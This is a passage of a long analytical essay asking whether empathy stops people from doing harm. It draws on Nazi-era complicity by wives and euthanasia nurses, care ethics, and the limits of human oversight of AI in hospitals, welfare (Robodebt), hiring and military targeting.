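If the first answer is true, Stangl could have got her husband out of Treblinka and didn't try. The second answer presents her as powerless and reduces his guilt, since it implies that he stayed to protect his family. Knittel suggests that by changing her answer, Stangl may have been standing by him once more. Nobody can check either version, because both are guesses about what he would have done under a threat he never faced. Even if he had left, the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camp, could have appointed another commandant.

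Stangl's case is difficult for the argument that empathy safeguards against harm. She noticed the harm, was moved by it, and correctly judged it to be wrong. Most people would hope that someone with those feelings, and so close to a killer, would try to stop him. But she also loved him, and as far as the record shows, she acted on that love.

### Whether comfort keeps a cruel system going

Some feminists have claimed that women's care keeps an unjust society stable. According to this "safety-valve" theory, men hurt one another in the struggle for status and cannot show weakness to their rivals. Women repair the damage at home, which releases tensions that might otherwise bring the system down.

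Bartky doubts that women's comfort is so effective. Men in prisons and armies manage without it for years. Praise from someone with little status may mean little to a man who cares what other men think. She knows of no evidence that men who bottle up their feelings are more rebellious, or that revolts break out when women stop supporting them. Married men do live longer, but perhaps because they eat better and their wives send them to the doctor, or because healthier men are more likely to marry. Many men with devoted wives still drink themselves to death. She concludes that the clearest damage is to the carers' own judgement.

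Research by the historian Gudrun Schwarz, which Knittel summarises, suggests that wives' support helped SS men carry out mass murder. Almost a quarter of a million women married SS men between 1931 and 1945, after the organisation had checked their ancestry, health and morals. Many lived beside camps and ghettos, where their role was to create a normal family life, with dinner parties and lessons for the children, so that the killing would seem like an ordinary job and the men could bear the strain. According to Schwarz, both the SS leadership and the wives believed the men could not have carried out the killings without their wives.

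That belief doesn't prove that the comfort worked. The SS also wanted its men to marry to produce "Aryan" children, so its marriage rule is weak evidence of how much comfort they needed. Still, Schwarz's findings and Bartky's doubts may both be right. A man who has lost an argument at the office can probably get over it alone, while someone who spends his days organising murder may need more help to think of himself as a decent family man.

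Knittel thinks that the SS wives were perpetrators "by any reasonable definition", although courts never tried them and post-war Germans tended to see them as loyal bystanders. Besides comforting their husbands, many used prisoners as servants, took stolen goods, and later helped the men escape. Some did paperwork for the killings. Knittel's conclusion therefore doesn't establish how much blame a woman deserves if she only comforted a killer.

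### Pity that turns towards oneself

Killers can also comfort themselves. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the camps, Arendt (1963) argues that most of the men in the SS shooting squads were not sadists, and that the SS tried to weed out those who enjoyed killing. Its leaders therefore had to get the men to overcome "the animal pity by which all normal men are affected" when they see physical suffering.

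Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, redirected the killers' pity toward themselves. Instead of thinking about the horrible things they had done to people, Arendt writes, they could think, "What horrible things I had to watch in the pursuance of my duties".

Eichmann gave the Israeli police an example of this, apparently without noticing. After he had seen the killing at Minsk, he complained to the SS commander in Lwów that shooting at women and children in this way was impossible because it was turning young Germans into sadists and "our own people" would go mad. He also told his superior that he couldn't sleep and had nightmares, but he went on organising the transports.

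In psychologists' terms, these men felt personal distress rather than compassion, and distressed people tend to leave if they easily can. Leaving the shooting squads was easier than the men later claimed. Arendt cites a legal scholar who found no case in the Nuremberg documents of an SS man being sentenced to death for refusing to take part in an execution. But Himmler had given them a reason to stay. He told their commanders that sticking it out while having "remained decent" had made them hard. A man who felt sick at what he was doing could take the feeling as a sign of strength, when it should have been a reason to stop.

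Arendt inferred this mainly from Himmler's speeches, which cannot show what the men thought as they fired. She says only that the trick was "probably very effective", and thinks the war itself, with death everywhere, also hardened people.

People with good intentions can also end up feeling for themselves when they try to empathise with others. *Radical Care* (Gawel, 2023) discusses the historian Saidiya Hartman's criticism of John Rankin, a white American who campaigned against slavery. In letters to his slave-owning brother, Rankin tried to convey the evil of slavery by imagining himself and his own family enslaved. Hartman objects that he "begins to feel for himself" rather than for the people who were actually enslaved. The letters may still have persuaded people, and Rankin was trying to end a wrong. But care workers can easily make the same mistake. A caseworker who has spent the day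 cutting people's home care may tell her colleagues how dreadful it was, and their sympathy may leave her feeling that the day was hardest on her.

### Nurses who killed gently

Arendt thought that "mercy death" had a greater effect on the killers' minds than any other phrase the Nazis used to disguise murder. It came from a 1939 decree in which Hitler authorised killing people with incurable illnesses. The patients had no say. *Nurses' Participation in the Nazi Euthanasia Programs* (Benedict and Kuhla, 1999) reports that by 1941 the programme had killed more than 70,000 psychiatric patients, mostly with gas. After public protests, Hitler stopped the gassing. Doctors and nurses then continued with overdoses, injections and starvation, and killed more people than before.

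Staff at Meseritz-Obrawalde, a psychiatric hospital in what is now Poland, probably killed at least 10,000 people. In 1965 fourteen of its nurses stood trial in Munich. One of them, whom Benedict and Kuhla call Anna G., faced charges over 150 deaths. She told investigators that she gave the poison "with a lot of compassion". She stroked the patients and told those who could understand that they were taking a cure. When someone found the drink too bitter, she coaxed them to finish it. She fetched a priest for a Catholic woman who knew she would die the next day. Another defendant, accused of 200 murders, said patients obeyed her "because I always performed my duty with love", according to Time's *West Germany*.

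Anna G., a nurse who poisoned patients, used cognitive empathy to work out what each patient would believe, and expressed empathy to get them to drink the poison. This probably spared some of them terror, and it also made the killing quieter and quicker. She was a killer and not merely an accomplice, but her kindness may have worked in the same way as a complicit carer's.

The nurses also supported each other. Anna G. explained that they always killed in pairs, partly because a nurse working alone might faint or shrink back. With two, one could help the other through "the weak moment". This may have been when a nurse's compassion came closest to stopping her, and her colleague's sympathy helped her get past it.

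The Meseritz-Obrawalde nurses were trying to avoid prison, so they had good reason to exaggerate their tenderness. Time also reported that staff forced tubes down the throats of patients who resisted. Wolland Blomberg's *A Criminological Study of The Meseritz-Obrawalde Nurses During the Second Euthanasia Phase* treats the claims of compassion as attempts to prove good character, and accepts that nobody can know whether the nurses thought this way at the time. But a gentle manner would have affected a frightened patient in much the same way whether or not the nurse felt any compassion.

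Wolland Blomberg attributes the nurses' killings less to empathy than to their training in obedience, the idea that some lives were not worth living, and the hospital's atmosphere of fear. The director threatened to report people to the Gestapo, the secret police, and some nurses were their families' only earners. McFarland-Icke (1999), in *Nurses in Nazi Germany*, concludes that the regime arranged institutions so that "the desire for psychological comfort would prevail over courage".

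Luise Erdmann's account shows how a nurse could begin to protect a patient and then stop. According to Time, she testified that when a doctor first ordered five grams of a sedative for a patient, she assumed it was a mistake and gave the normal half gram. Then she asked the head physician, who told her the orders came from above. "If it hadn't been legal," she said in court, "wouldn't the police have come?" Prosecutors accused her of taking part in 210 killings.

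Refusing was possible. Elly Buchsenschuss, a head nurse at Obrawalde, would not kill patients even when her superiors threatened her. The hospital demoted her but did nothing worse, and it went on killing patients without her. Decades of trials have produced no proof that anyone went to prison or died for refusing to take part in these killings. The nurses may not have known that refusing was unlikely to bring such punishment.

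The Obrawalde nurses were also unusual. Linda Shields, who studies nursing under the Nazis, says that only a minority of nurses took part in the killings and that most cared for their patients, according to BioEdge's *Role of nurses in Third Reich "overlooked"*. Most of the others presumably never had to choose whether to take part, so their decency is weak evidence of how many would have refused.

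The Munich judge acquitted all fourteen, calling them "automatic robots" too simple-minded to realise the killing was illegal. Wolland Blomberg thinks they killed knowingly. Other courts had been harsher. Irmgard Huber, chief nurse at Hadamar, another killing hospital, helped to select victims and falsified death certificates. She received 25 years in prison as an accomplice to murder, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Deadly Medicine*.

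### Whose job it is to care

The judge's opinion of the nurses fitted an old view of their work. Wolland Blomberg explains that in nineteenth-century Germany, nursing was an unpaid religious calling for women that required selfless devotion to patients as well as humility and obedience. An institution that trains people to be both devoted and obedient gets staff who comfort patients well and notice when they are in danger, but who rarely object or do much about it because they have been taught to obey.

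Caring jobs still combine emotional skill with low rank. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour", which she defined as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display" (quoted in Anderson, *Hermeneutic Labor*, 2023). Her best-known example is flight attendants, whose airlines paid them to be warm to every passenger. After deregulation, they had to do this for many more passengers on each flight, who were more often angry about delays. Some attendants began to feel false or empty, and could no longer tell what they felt. Bartky cites these findings but thinks sincere care for a loved one carries different risks.

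Anderson distinguishes emotional labour, which is managing feelings, from hermeneutic labour, which is interpreting them. A nurse who smiles and squeezes an old man's hand while he tells a story she has heard many times is doing emotional labour. If she wonders on the way home whether she could have told him so without hurting him, she is doing hermeneutic labour, which is close to what psychologists call cognitive empathy. Anderson thinks that in relationships between men and women, women clearly do more hermeneutic labour. Whether they do more emotional labour overall is less certain. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues that men work hard at appearing stoic, and Hochschild herself counted the work of debt collectors, whose job is to inspire fear, as emotional labour.

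People expect care from women partly because girls learn early to provide it. Bartky describes girls being raised to find satisfaction in pleasing others and to put their own needs second. Dependence adds to this, because someone who relies on another person's money or goodwill has to know that person's mood. Gawel also gives an economic reason. When people treat care as natural to women, employers can pay very little for it, and families nothing. Migrant women now do much of this work, alone in other people's homes and often without basic legal protection. Gawel traces part of this pattern in the United States to slavery and segregation.

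If empathy is partly learned work, a person assigned to check an AI system's decisions may lack the skill or have no energy left to use it. Employers also decide what the work is for. An airline pays its attendants to keep passengers calm about a late flight, not to find out why it is late. And if low-ranking workers do most of the caring, the people with the most practice at noticing distress often have the least authority to act on it.

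Still, empathy learned as a skill may be more dependable than a natural gift, because an employer can teach it, allow time for it and pay people properly to use it.

### What care ethicists can reply

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from the fact that people depend on one another and treat caring well as central to morality. Its defenders, who include Noddings, the political theorist Joan Tronto and the philosopher Virginia Held, can reply that Bartky's examples show care going wrong. Good care considers everyone affected rather than just pleasing whoever is in the room, and it sometimes requires confrontation. A wife who really cared about the nursing home manager would care what kind of man he was becoming, and would tell him to stop.

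Tronto's version of the theory supports this reply best. She and Berenice Fisher, quoted by Gawel, define care as everything we do to "maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'", including our bodies and our environment. That world includes the sedated residents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology*, Tronto wants to combine care with justice, while Noddings would replace justice with care. Bartky's argument is harder for Noddings to answer, because being engrossed in one person produces the lean Bartky describes.

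The philosopher Margaret Little offers another defence of care, arguing that caring about people enables us to see what morality requires. In her view, someone who knows that a thing is painful but doesn't see the pain as bad has missed a moral fact, much as a person who has never seen green lacks the full concept of it. By this standard, nurses who stroked their patients' hair and poisoned them also missed a moral fact, so whatever they felt was not the kind of care Little defends.

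Nancy Hirschmann, a political theorist who once championed care ethics, warns in Boston Review that caring for someone can lead people to do wrong. One of her students asked for extra time on an exam to attend a memorial service in California. The student's mother confirmed the story in writing, and again when the dean's office checked. That weekend Hirschmann saw the student queuing outside a sorority house. She also mentions white mothers who screamed at black schoolchildren to "protect" their own children from integration. Hirschmann thinks these mothers really were caring. A safeguard based on care depends on how people care in practice, which includes cases like these, and not on the ideal.

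Other feminists doubt that carers will confront the people they depend on. Claudia Card argues that women's care is sometimes misplaced gratitude towards men who could abuse them, and that many women try to keep every relationship going because they are afraid to say no. Jean Hampton thinks that carers need some self-interest so that they don't lose themselves in serving others. This can also protect third parties, because a carer who believes that her own judgement counts will find it easier to bear a husband's or manager's anger. Bartky welcomed the hope of bringing women's care into politics and business, and asked only that defenders of care study its temptations as closely as its virtues.

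### A kind word before an unsafe discharge

In this invented case, a 79-year-old woman is recovering from a hip operation. An AI system recommends sending her home today, partly because her record lists a husband at the same address. The doctor agrees and moves on. But her husband has dementia, and she looks after him. The nurse knows this because the woman told her on the first night.

The woman says she doesn't think she can manage the stairs. The nurse sits down, takes her hand, and tells her that everyone is nervous about going home and that she'll sleep better in her own bed. The woman stops objecting and signs the form.

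The nurse hasn't lied, and her sympathy may be sincere, but she is complicit in the discharge if she thinks it is unsafe and could have said so. Unlike the manager's wife, who steadies the person doing the wrong, the nurse steadies the person who will suffer from it. The Obrawalde nurses did the same, though this hospital means no harm and the comparison is only about how kindness affects someone's willingness to resist.

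Suppose 100 patients receive unsafe discharges like this one. If they learn of the decision from a curt printed notice, 40 object and half succeed, so 20 stay in hospital until it is safe to leave. If a nurse breaks the news kindly, only 10 object and 5 stay, so 15 more patients go home before it is safe. Yet a survey would probably show that patients felt better cared for with the nurse, and the hospital might conclude that keeping a human involved had worked.

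A nurse who met Tronto's standard would be just as gentle, but she would tell the woman that she is worried too and explain how to ask for a review. She would also have to consider the husband and the man on a trolley downstairs who needs the bed. If it turns out that a daughter is coming to stay for a month and the discharge is safe, holding the woman's hand and talking about sleeping in her own bed would be good care. The nurse can't know whether the discharge is safe until someone checks, so she should ring the doctor about the husband before she sits down with the woman.

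## Whether people overseeing AI can act on their empathy

If the nurse does ring the doctor about the husband with dementia, the outcome depends on who answers, how much time they have, and whether either of them can change the decision. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was in a similar position a few years ago, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the charge nurse followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys weren't working properly, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway, and he refused.

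According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a physician overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case, so the story rests on Hart's account. If he is right, all four steps from noticing a harm to stopping it worked, although the last depended on a doctor happening to overhear. Concern for the woman may explain why Hart was willing to defy the order, but he knew it was wrong because he knew about kidneys. An equally kind nurse without that knowledge would probably have started the drip.

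### Nurses who notice and can't change anything

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes nurses who were less able to act on their empathy. The report, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opens with Susan, an invented nurse whose day combines the experiences of real ones. Susan is working a night shift that she had asked not to work. All week she has tried and failed to find someone who can override the AI scheduling system. While she is checking on one patient, a virtual nurse whose name she never learns sends her to another, who might fall. An older man who can't understand how to follow up with his specialists throws a shoe at the screen where an AI nurse is explaining his discharge, and Susan doesn't blame him.

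Wells and Park drew on eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60, according to the Chinese news service Gelonghui. All of them belonged to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against much of the AI in hospitals. Wells and Park acknowledge that a sample this small can't show how common these experiences are. HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, objects that the opinions of 16 union members don't measure how well its scheduling software works.

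HCA developed that software, Timpani, with the data company Palantir, and uses it at about 130 of its 190 locations. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises a *Wired* investigation of the software. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, described recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior and she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided her colleagues through milder cases.

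Retzloff could see patients waiting but could not change the roster. Nurses told *Wired* that some local managers used to be able to edit Timpani's schedules, but that staff must now flag a bad shift to a central team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the staff. If that is accurate, the people who can fix a dangerous shift never see the ward. HCA says that nursing leaders make the final decisions, and denies that Timpani is designed to cut staffing at patients' expense. One of its executives wrote that over 98 per cent of schedules include a mix of skill and experience.

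Averages like these can be accurate and still hide serious problems. HCA says Timpani assigns nurses to work on about 1 per cent of the days they ask to have off, while a nurse in Missouri says almost everyone at one facility lost such a day within a year. If each request carried an independent 1 per cent risk, a nurse who made 50 requests would have a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Many nurses could therefore have a grievance even if HCA's figure is right, although the Missouri facility would still seem to be doing worse than average. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that some nurses in Wells and Park's study said the software had made them work six shifts in a row.

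Other tools make it harder for nurses to argue for a patient. In early 2024 National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members. Half said their employers used algorithms to score how ill patients were and predict how much nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69 per cent said the scores didn't match their own assessments. Where hospitals used scores to predict complications or readiness for discharge, 40 per cent of nurses said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement.

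The respondents were union members who chose to take part, and a mismatch between a nurse's assessment and the algorithm's doesn't show which was right. The 40 per cent figure is more troubling, because a nurse who can't enter a correction may be unable to help a patient even when she is right.

*I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, Kennedy and Cockerell's essay for Coda Story, gives a nurse's account of losing influence over staffing. The hospital's early tools alerted staff when they had missed a step in a patient's treatment. Later it adopted scores that ran "on a scale of one to infinity" and nobody understood. Nurses could no longer point to a number that showed a patient was too sick to share a nurse. They presumably cared about their patients as much as before, but they no longer had evidence that managers would accept.

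### Too many alarms and too few nurses

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false alarms. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, says it tests its AI tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. But hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from the high-risk patients they are already most worried about.

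Exhaustion may also weaken the concern itself. In *Healthcare patients aren’t a priority if nurses are breaking*, Hensley (2026), a hospice nurse, describes sobbing in her car after a shift and says that hospitals expect nurses to absorb other people's suffering but give them no time to process it. She cites a 2024 study that linked nurses' burnout to poorer patient safety. Short staffing could cause both, so the link doesn't prove that burnout harms patients. But psychologists usually count emotional detachment from patients as part of burnout, and a detached nurse is less likely to be moved by a harm she notices.

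Experienced staff also leave. Hensley reports that 17.6 per cent of registered nurses in US hospitals left their jobs in 2025, and some of them must have known where the software tends to go wrong. She cites a national shortage of 158,600 nurses, whereas Wells and Park say there is no shortage and blame hospitals for understaffing wards to save money. In either case, a nurse with too many patients has only a few minutes for each.

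### When overseers follow biased advice

Overseers with the time and authority to overrule an AI may still defer to it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job candidates of different races for 16 occupations. They controlled the quality of the résumés and signalled race through names and affinity-group memberships. People chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no advice from the simulated AI system, or when its advice showed no racial preference. When the system favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time.

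The participants were free to reject the advice, so lack of power can't explain the result. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed the bias. Professionals seem susceptible too. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. These professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

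Empathy had little chance to help in these experiments because participants read about candidates without meeting them, but many real overseers work the same way. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case, since choosing either of two qualified candidates looks reasonable. The unfairness appears only when someone counts many such choices, and the resulting statistic can't evoke the sympathy that a person would.

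More encouragingly, taking an implicit association test beforehand could make participants 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how closely people link race with status. A short exercise that makes people think about their own biases may therefore help a little, at least for the next hour.

### How oversight can excuse a bad system

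Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such evidence undermines many official policies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 of them. Some banned decisions made "solely" by machines, while others called for officials to use their discretion or required "meaningful" human input. All of them depended on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that people mostly can't, so the policies don't provide the protection they are meant to.

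Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight do harm. An agency that might have had to abandon a flawed algorithm can keep it by adding a person to check the results. This reassures the public and lets the agency blame the checker when something goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". A caring checker may make this worse, because people find it more reassuring to hear that a nurse looks at every case than that a clerk does, even if neither can change anything.

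A checker who catches one error in eight is better than none if the agency would use the same algorithm either way, but not if the algorithm was approved only because someone would be checking it. Green therefore wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that experiments support the kind of oversight they propose. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. This would prevent some bad systems, but it would also delay good ones, and human decisions in the meantime may be worse than the algorithm's.

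Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when someone uses a human presence to make an AI system look safer than it is, just as greenwashing makes a company look greener than it is. They trace part of the problem to the phrase "human in the loop". In early research on remotely controlled machines, the loop consisted of information travelling from a machine's sensors to an operator and the operator's commands travelling back. In an office, being "in the loop" often means only that someone sends you a copy, so the phrase can suggest that a person has control when they merely receive information.

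The law can encourage humanwashing too. Wilson and colleagues point out that some EU data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may avoid them by involving a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed this loophole by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even when a person at the lender formally decides. Some new laws still use the word "solely". Bot Mutiny reports that a 2026 California law bars employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers, though it also requires human review and written notice.

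Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and others. On average, people working with AI made worse decisions than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was clearest when the AI was better than the people. Wilson and colleagues suggest that better models may therefore lead to worse outcomes, but this doesn't follow. Suppose doctors are right 70 per cent of the time, an AI system 90 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. In this invented example, the combination is worse than the AI alone but better than the doctors alone. The review does show that adding a person to a system can make it less accurate, and an agency should find out whether it has.

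Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight fails easily, but think better design could help. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They define oversight as a deliberate activity carried out by assigned, trained staff, and judge it by whether it makes harms rarer and less severe. By that standard, a hospital can't claim effective oversight just because its nurses are kind and present.

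The most useful distinction Gaube and colleagues make is between correcting a case and correcting a system. For example, a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's AI-generated report, while a system designer watches for errors across many patients and may retrain the model. Compliance officers can also order changes when the system breaks the rules. Empathy is most likely to affect work like the radiologist's, where there is one patient to think about. But if the same error recurs, somebody has to tell the people who can change the model what the radiologist learned. The framework is based on research in several fields, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that adopt it prevent more harm.

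### Robodebt and the staff who objected

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when nobody makes that connection. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated data-matching to look for welfare overpayments. The system wasn't AI in the modern sense, and its central mistake was simple arithmetic. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

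Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so all 13 of her reports would look false. Unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government would demand repayment.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer usually looked into a mismatch, for instance by asking the employer. The scheme left most of this work to the person accused. Agency staff now mainly answered telephones and processed debts the system had already raised. Many could hear what it was doing to people. Two mothers later told the official inquiry about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

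Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, understood the error and cared about the distress it caused. In early 2017 she wrote to the head of her department, the most senior person she could reach, to explain that the new process was raising debts that a proper check would have shown to be wrong. Senior officials heard her concerns, but the scheme continued, and she had no power to stop it.

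Others had more formal authority. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not a lawful basis for these debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that the department had not proved the debt. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed. But the department didn't challenge them in a higher court, the tribunal didn't publish them, and everyone else kept receiving demands. The government conceded that averaging was unlawful only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought with the help of a legal aid service.

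The Australian government announced in 2020 that it would refund about A$720 million on some 470,000 debts raised under the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It lasted over four years although staff, lawyers and a tribunal member had all recognised the problem. More empathy among the telephone staff would have made some calls kinder. Empathy might have ended the scheme sooner if it had moved the department's leaders, but they were the least likely to take those calls.

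### The school in Minab

Military targeting gives overseers even less contact and time. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Working around the clock, one person approving 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, and ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes. The actual division of work isn't public, but at this pace it would probably be hard to consider each target with care.

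One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

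Each suggested cause gives a different reason why a sympathetic overseer would have failed to stop the strike. If the intelligence was out of date, the person who approved the strike may not have known that there were children in the building, so empathy for them could not have affected the decision. If officers ignored warnings, someone noticed the danger but couldn't get the strike stopped. If staff relied too much on AI, they may have had the information and authority to question the target but not used them. More than one of these may be true.

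In Human Rights Watch's argument, the merciful soldier can see the man he spares. An officer who approves an entry on a target list may never see the people a strike would harm, whether a person or a machine wrote the list. The fact that a human made the final decision therefore doesn't show that they had any chance to feel mercy. The bombing of the school in Minab also doesn't show that people without AI would have spared it, since armies bombed schools by mistake long before they had AI.

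### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, so Article 14, its rule on human oversight, would not have applied to Maven. The article covers high-risk civilian uses, such as hiring and public benefits. A related article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

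These duties directly address the problem of powerless overseers, but they cover contact and time much less. An employer could give a well-trained reviewer full authority to overrule the system but only three minutes to read each file. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. A reviewer who refuses to approve a decision that is lawful but cruel has less protection.

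An August 2025 Illinois law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative tasks and some supporting work, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. They may not use it to detect clients' emotions or mental states. Companies and professionals who break the law face fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

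The law allows only people to do the parts of therapy where empathy seems to matter most. It makes a licensed therapist responsible, but it can't ensure that the therapist is attentive or that a client can afford one. Someone who would have talked to a therapy chatbot at three in the morning may now talk to no one, or to a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy.

Many tools that nurses complain about receive little official scrutiny in the United States. For example, the scores that predict how much nursing a patient needs are not currently subject to government review, according to the AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*. Many hospitals also lack clear standards for validating AI tools or deciding who is accountable for them, says Antonia Villarruel, the dean of Penn's nursing school, in Penn Today's *AI in nursing raises questions about safety,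 ethics, and human care*.

### Contact and time

Overseers are more likely to notice a harm if they have some contact with the person affected. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, told Scientific American that a medical record leaves out how the patient walks and answers questions. The care worker in the first example knew the old man's fridge was empty because she had been in his kitchen.

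Even a photograph of the patient might help radiologists catch abnormalities. In 2008 Yehonatan Turner, a radiologist in Jerusalem, told a conference about an experiment in which radiologists read scans with the patient's photograph attached. Some of the scans contained an unexpected abnormality, and Turner's team showed these to the radiologists again three months later without the photograph. The radiologists failed to report about 80 per cent of the abnormalities they had reported the first time. The drop is large, but everyone saw the photograph first, and doctors often read the same scan differently on different days. A better test would also have repeated some scans with the photograph.

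Contact also makes partiality more likely, as with the carer who jumped 40 places in the queue, and it takes time. A reviewer with 40 files and an eight-hour day has 12 minutes per file, while a home visit might take two hours. An agency that can't visit everyone could still visit before irreversible decisions, such as moving someone out of their home.

### Authority, protection and appeal

UC Davis Health's experience with the BioButton shows what nurses can do when an institution has to listen. In 2023, the hospital introduced the device, a chest-worn sensor that continuously tracks vital signs, in a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found its alerts vague. Managers had told nurses it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but she objected that changes in heart rate and breathing come late in such a stroke, after signs the device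 didn't measure, such as slurred speech.

Beebe's union contract entitled her to a formal discussion with managers before the BioButton arrived. She says they had few clear answers and treated nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. But the hospital ran the device alongside its existing monitors, and after about a year decided not to adopt it. Beebe says nurses had been noticing trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital says only that the device's alerts offered no clear advantage. In either case, the hospital compared the tool with what staff could already do and was willing to abandon it.

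Most refusals carry a personal risk. According to IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, National Nurses United wants to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice. Such protection might have made Hart's refusal easier and encouraged a less confident colleague to refuse too. Most of the volunteers in the Brussels scanner seemed to need only to hear that they were free to refuse, but hospital staff may need more than that because their jobs are at stake.

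People who raise concerns about the system itself also need protection. In July 2026 Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company, alleging that it had fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. She also accuses HCA of routinely deleting data needed to audit the tool. HCA had not responded in court when *Wired* reported on the case, and no court has ruled on her claims. Even if she loses, colleagues may conclude that people who speak up risk being fired.

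Protecting every refusal would also put patients at risk, because some nurses will wrongly ignore a sepsis alert and early treatment saves lives. A hospital could protect anyone who refuses in good faith, as long as they record a reason and call a second person at once. In Hart's case, this rule would have brought in the physician, who instead became involved by luck.

Appeals help when the overseer notices nothing, because the person affected usually knows what the system got wrong. GH knew why she had missed her payments, and the student in the Robodebt example would know which months she had worked. But people who are ill, frightened or ashamed often don't appeal, so an appeal process works better if someone offers to help with the form. Appeal decisions must also reach whoever maintains the automated system. Carney's rulings corrected individual debts, but the system kept using the same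 arithmetic and produced thousands more.

### Practising moral judgement

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) want to train overseers' moral judgement directly. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, they argue that organisations treat oversight as a procedure, much like the algorithms it is meant to check. They propose "moral exercises" based partly on how early monastic communities made decisions together. Those communities were small but varied, and had to prevent senior members from dominating.

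Between June and December 2024, Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots, with a company, a group of AI researchers and a group of students. Participants read a short description of an AI application related to their work or studies. Each privately wrote down the risks they saw, chose the most serious one, and proposed a recommendation. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading out what they had written, without explaining or defending it, while the others took notes as faithfully as they could. Finally, each participant read out a recommendation from someone else that seemed especially relevant.

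Writing first gives quiet people something to say before confident people speak, and taking faithful notes makes it harder to prepare a rebuttal while pretending to listen. Following these rules is practice in cognitive empathy towards colleagues, and it may bring up harms that one person would have missed. For example, a receptionist might think of patients who don't speak the language, and an engineer might think of outdated records.

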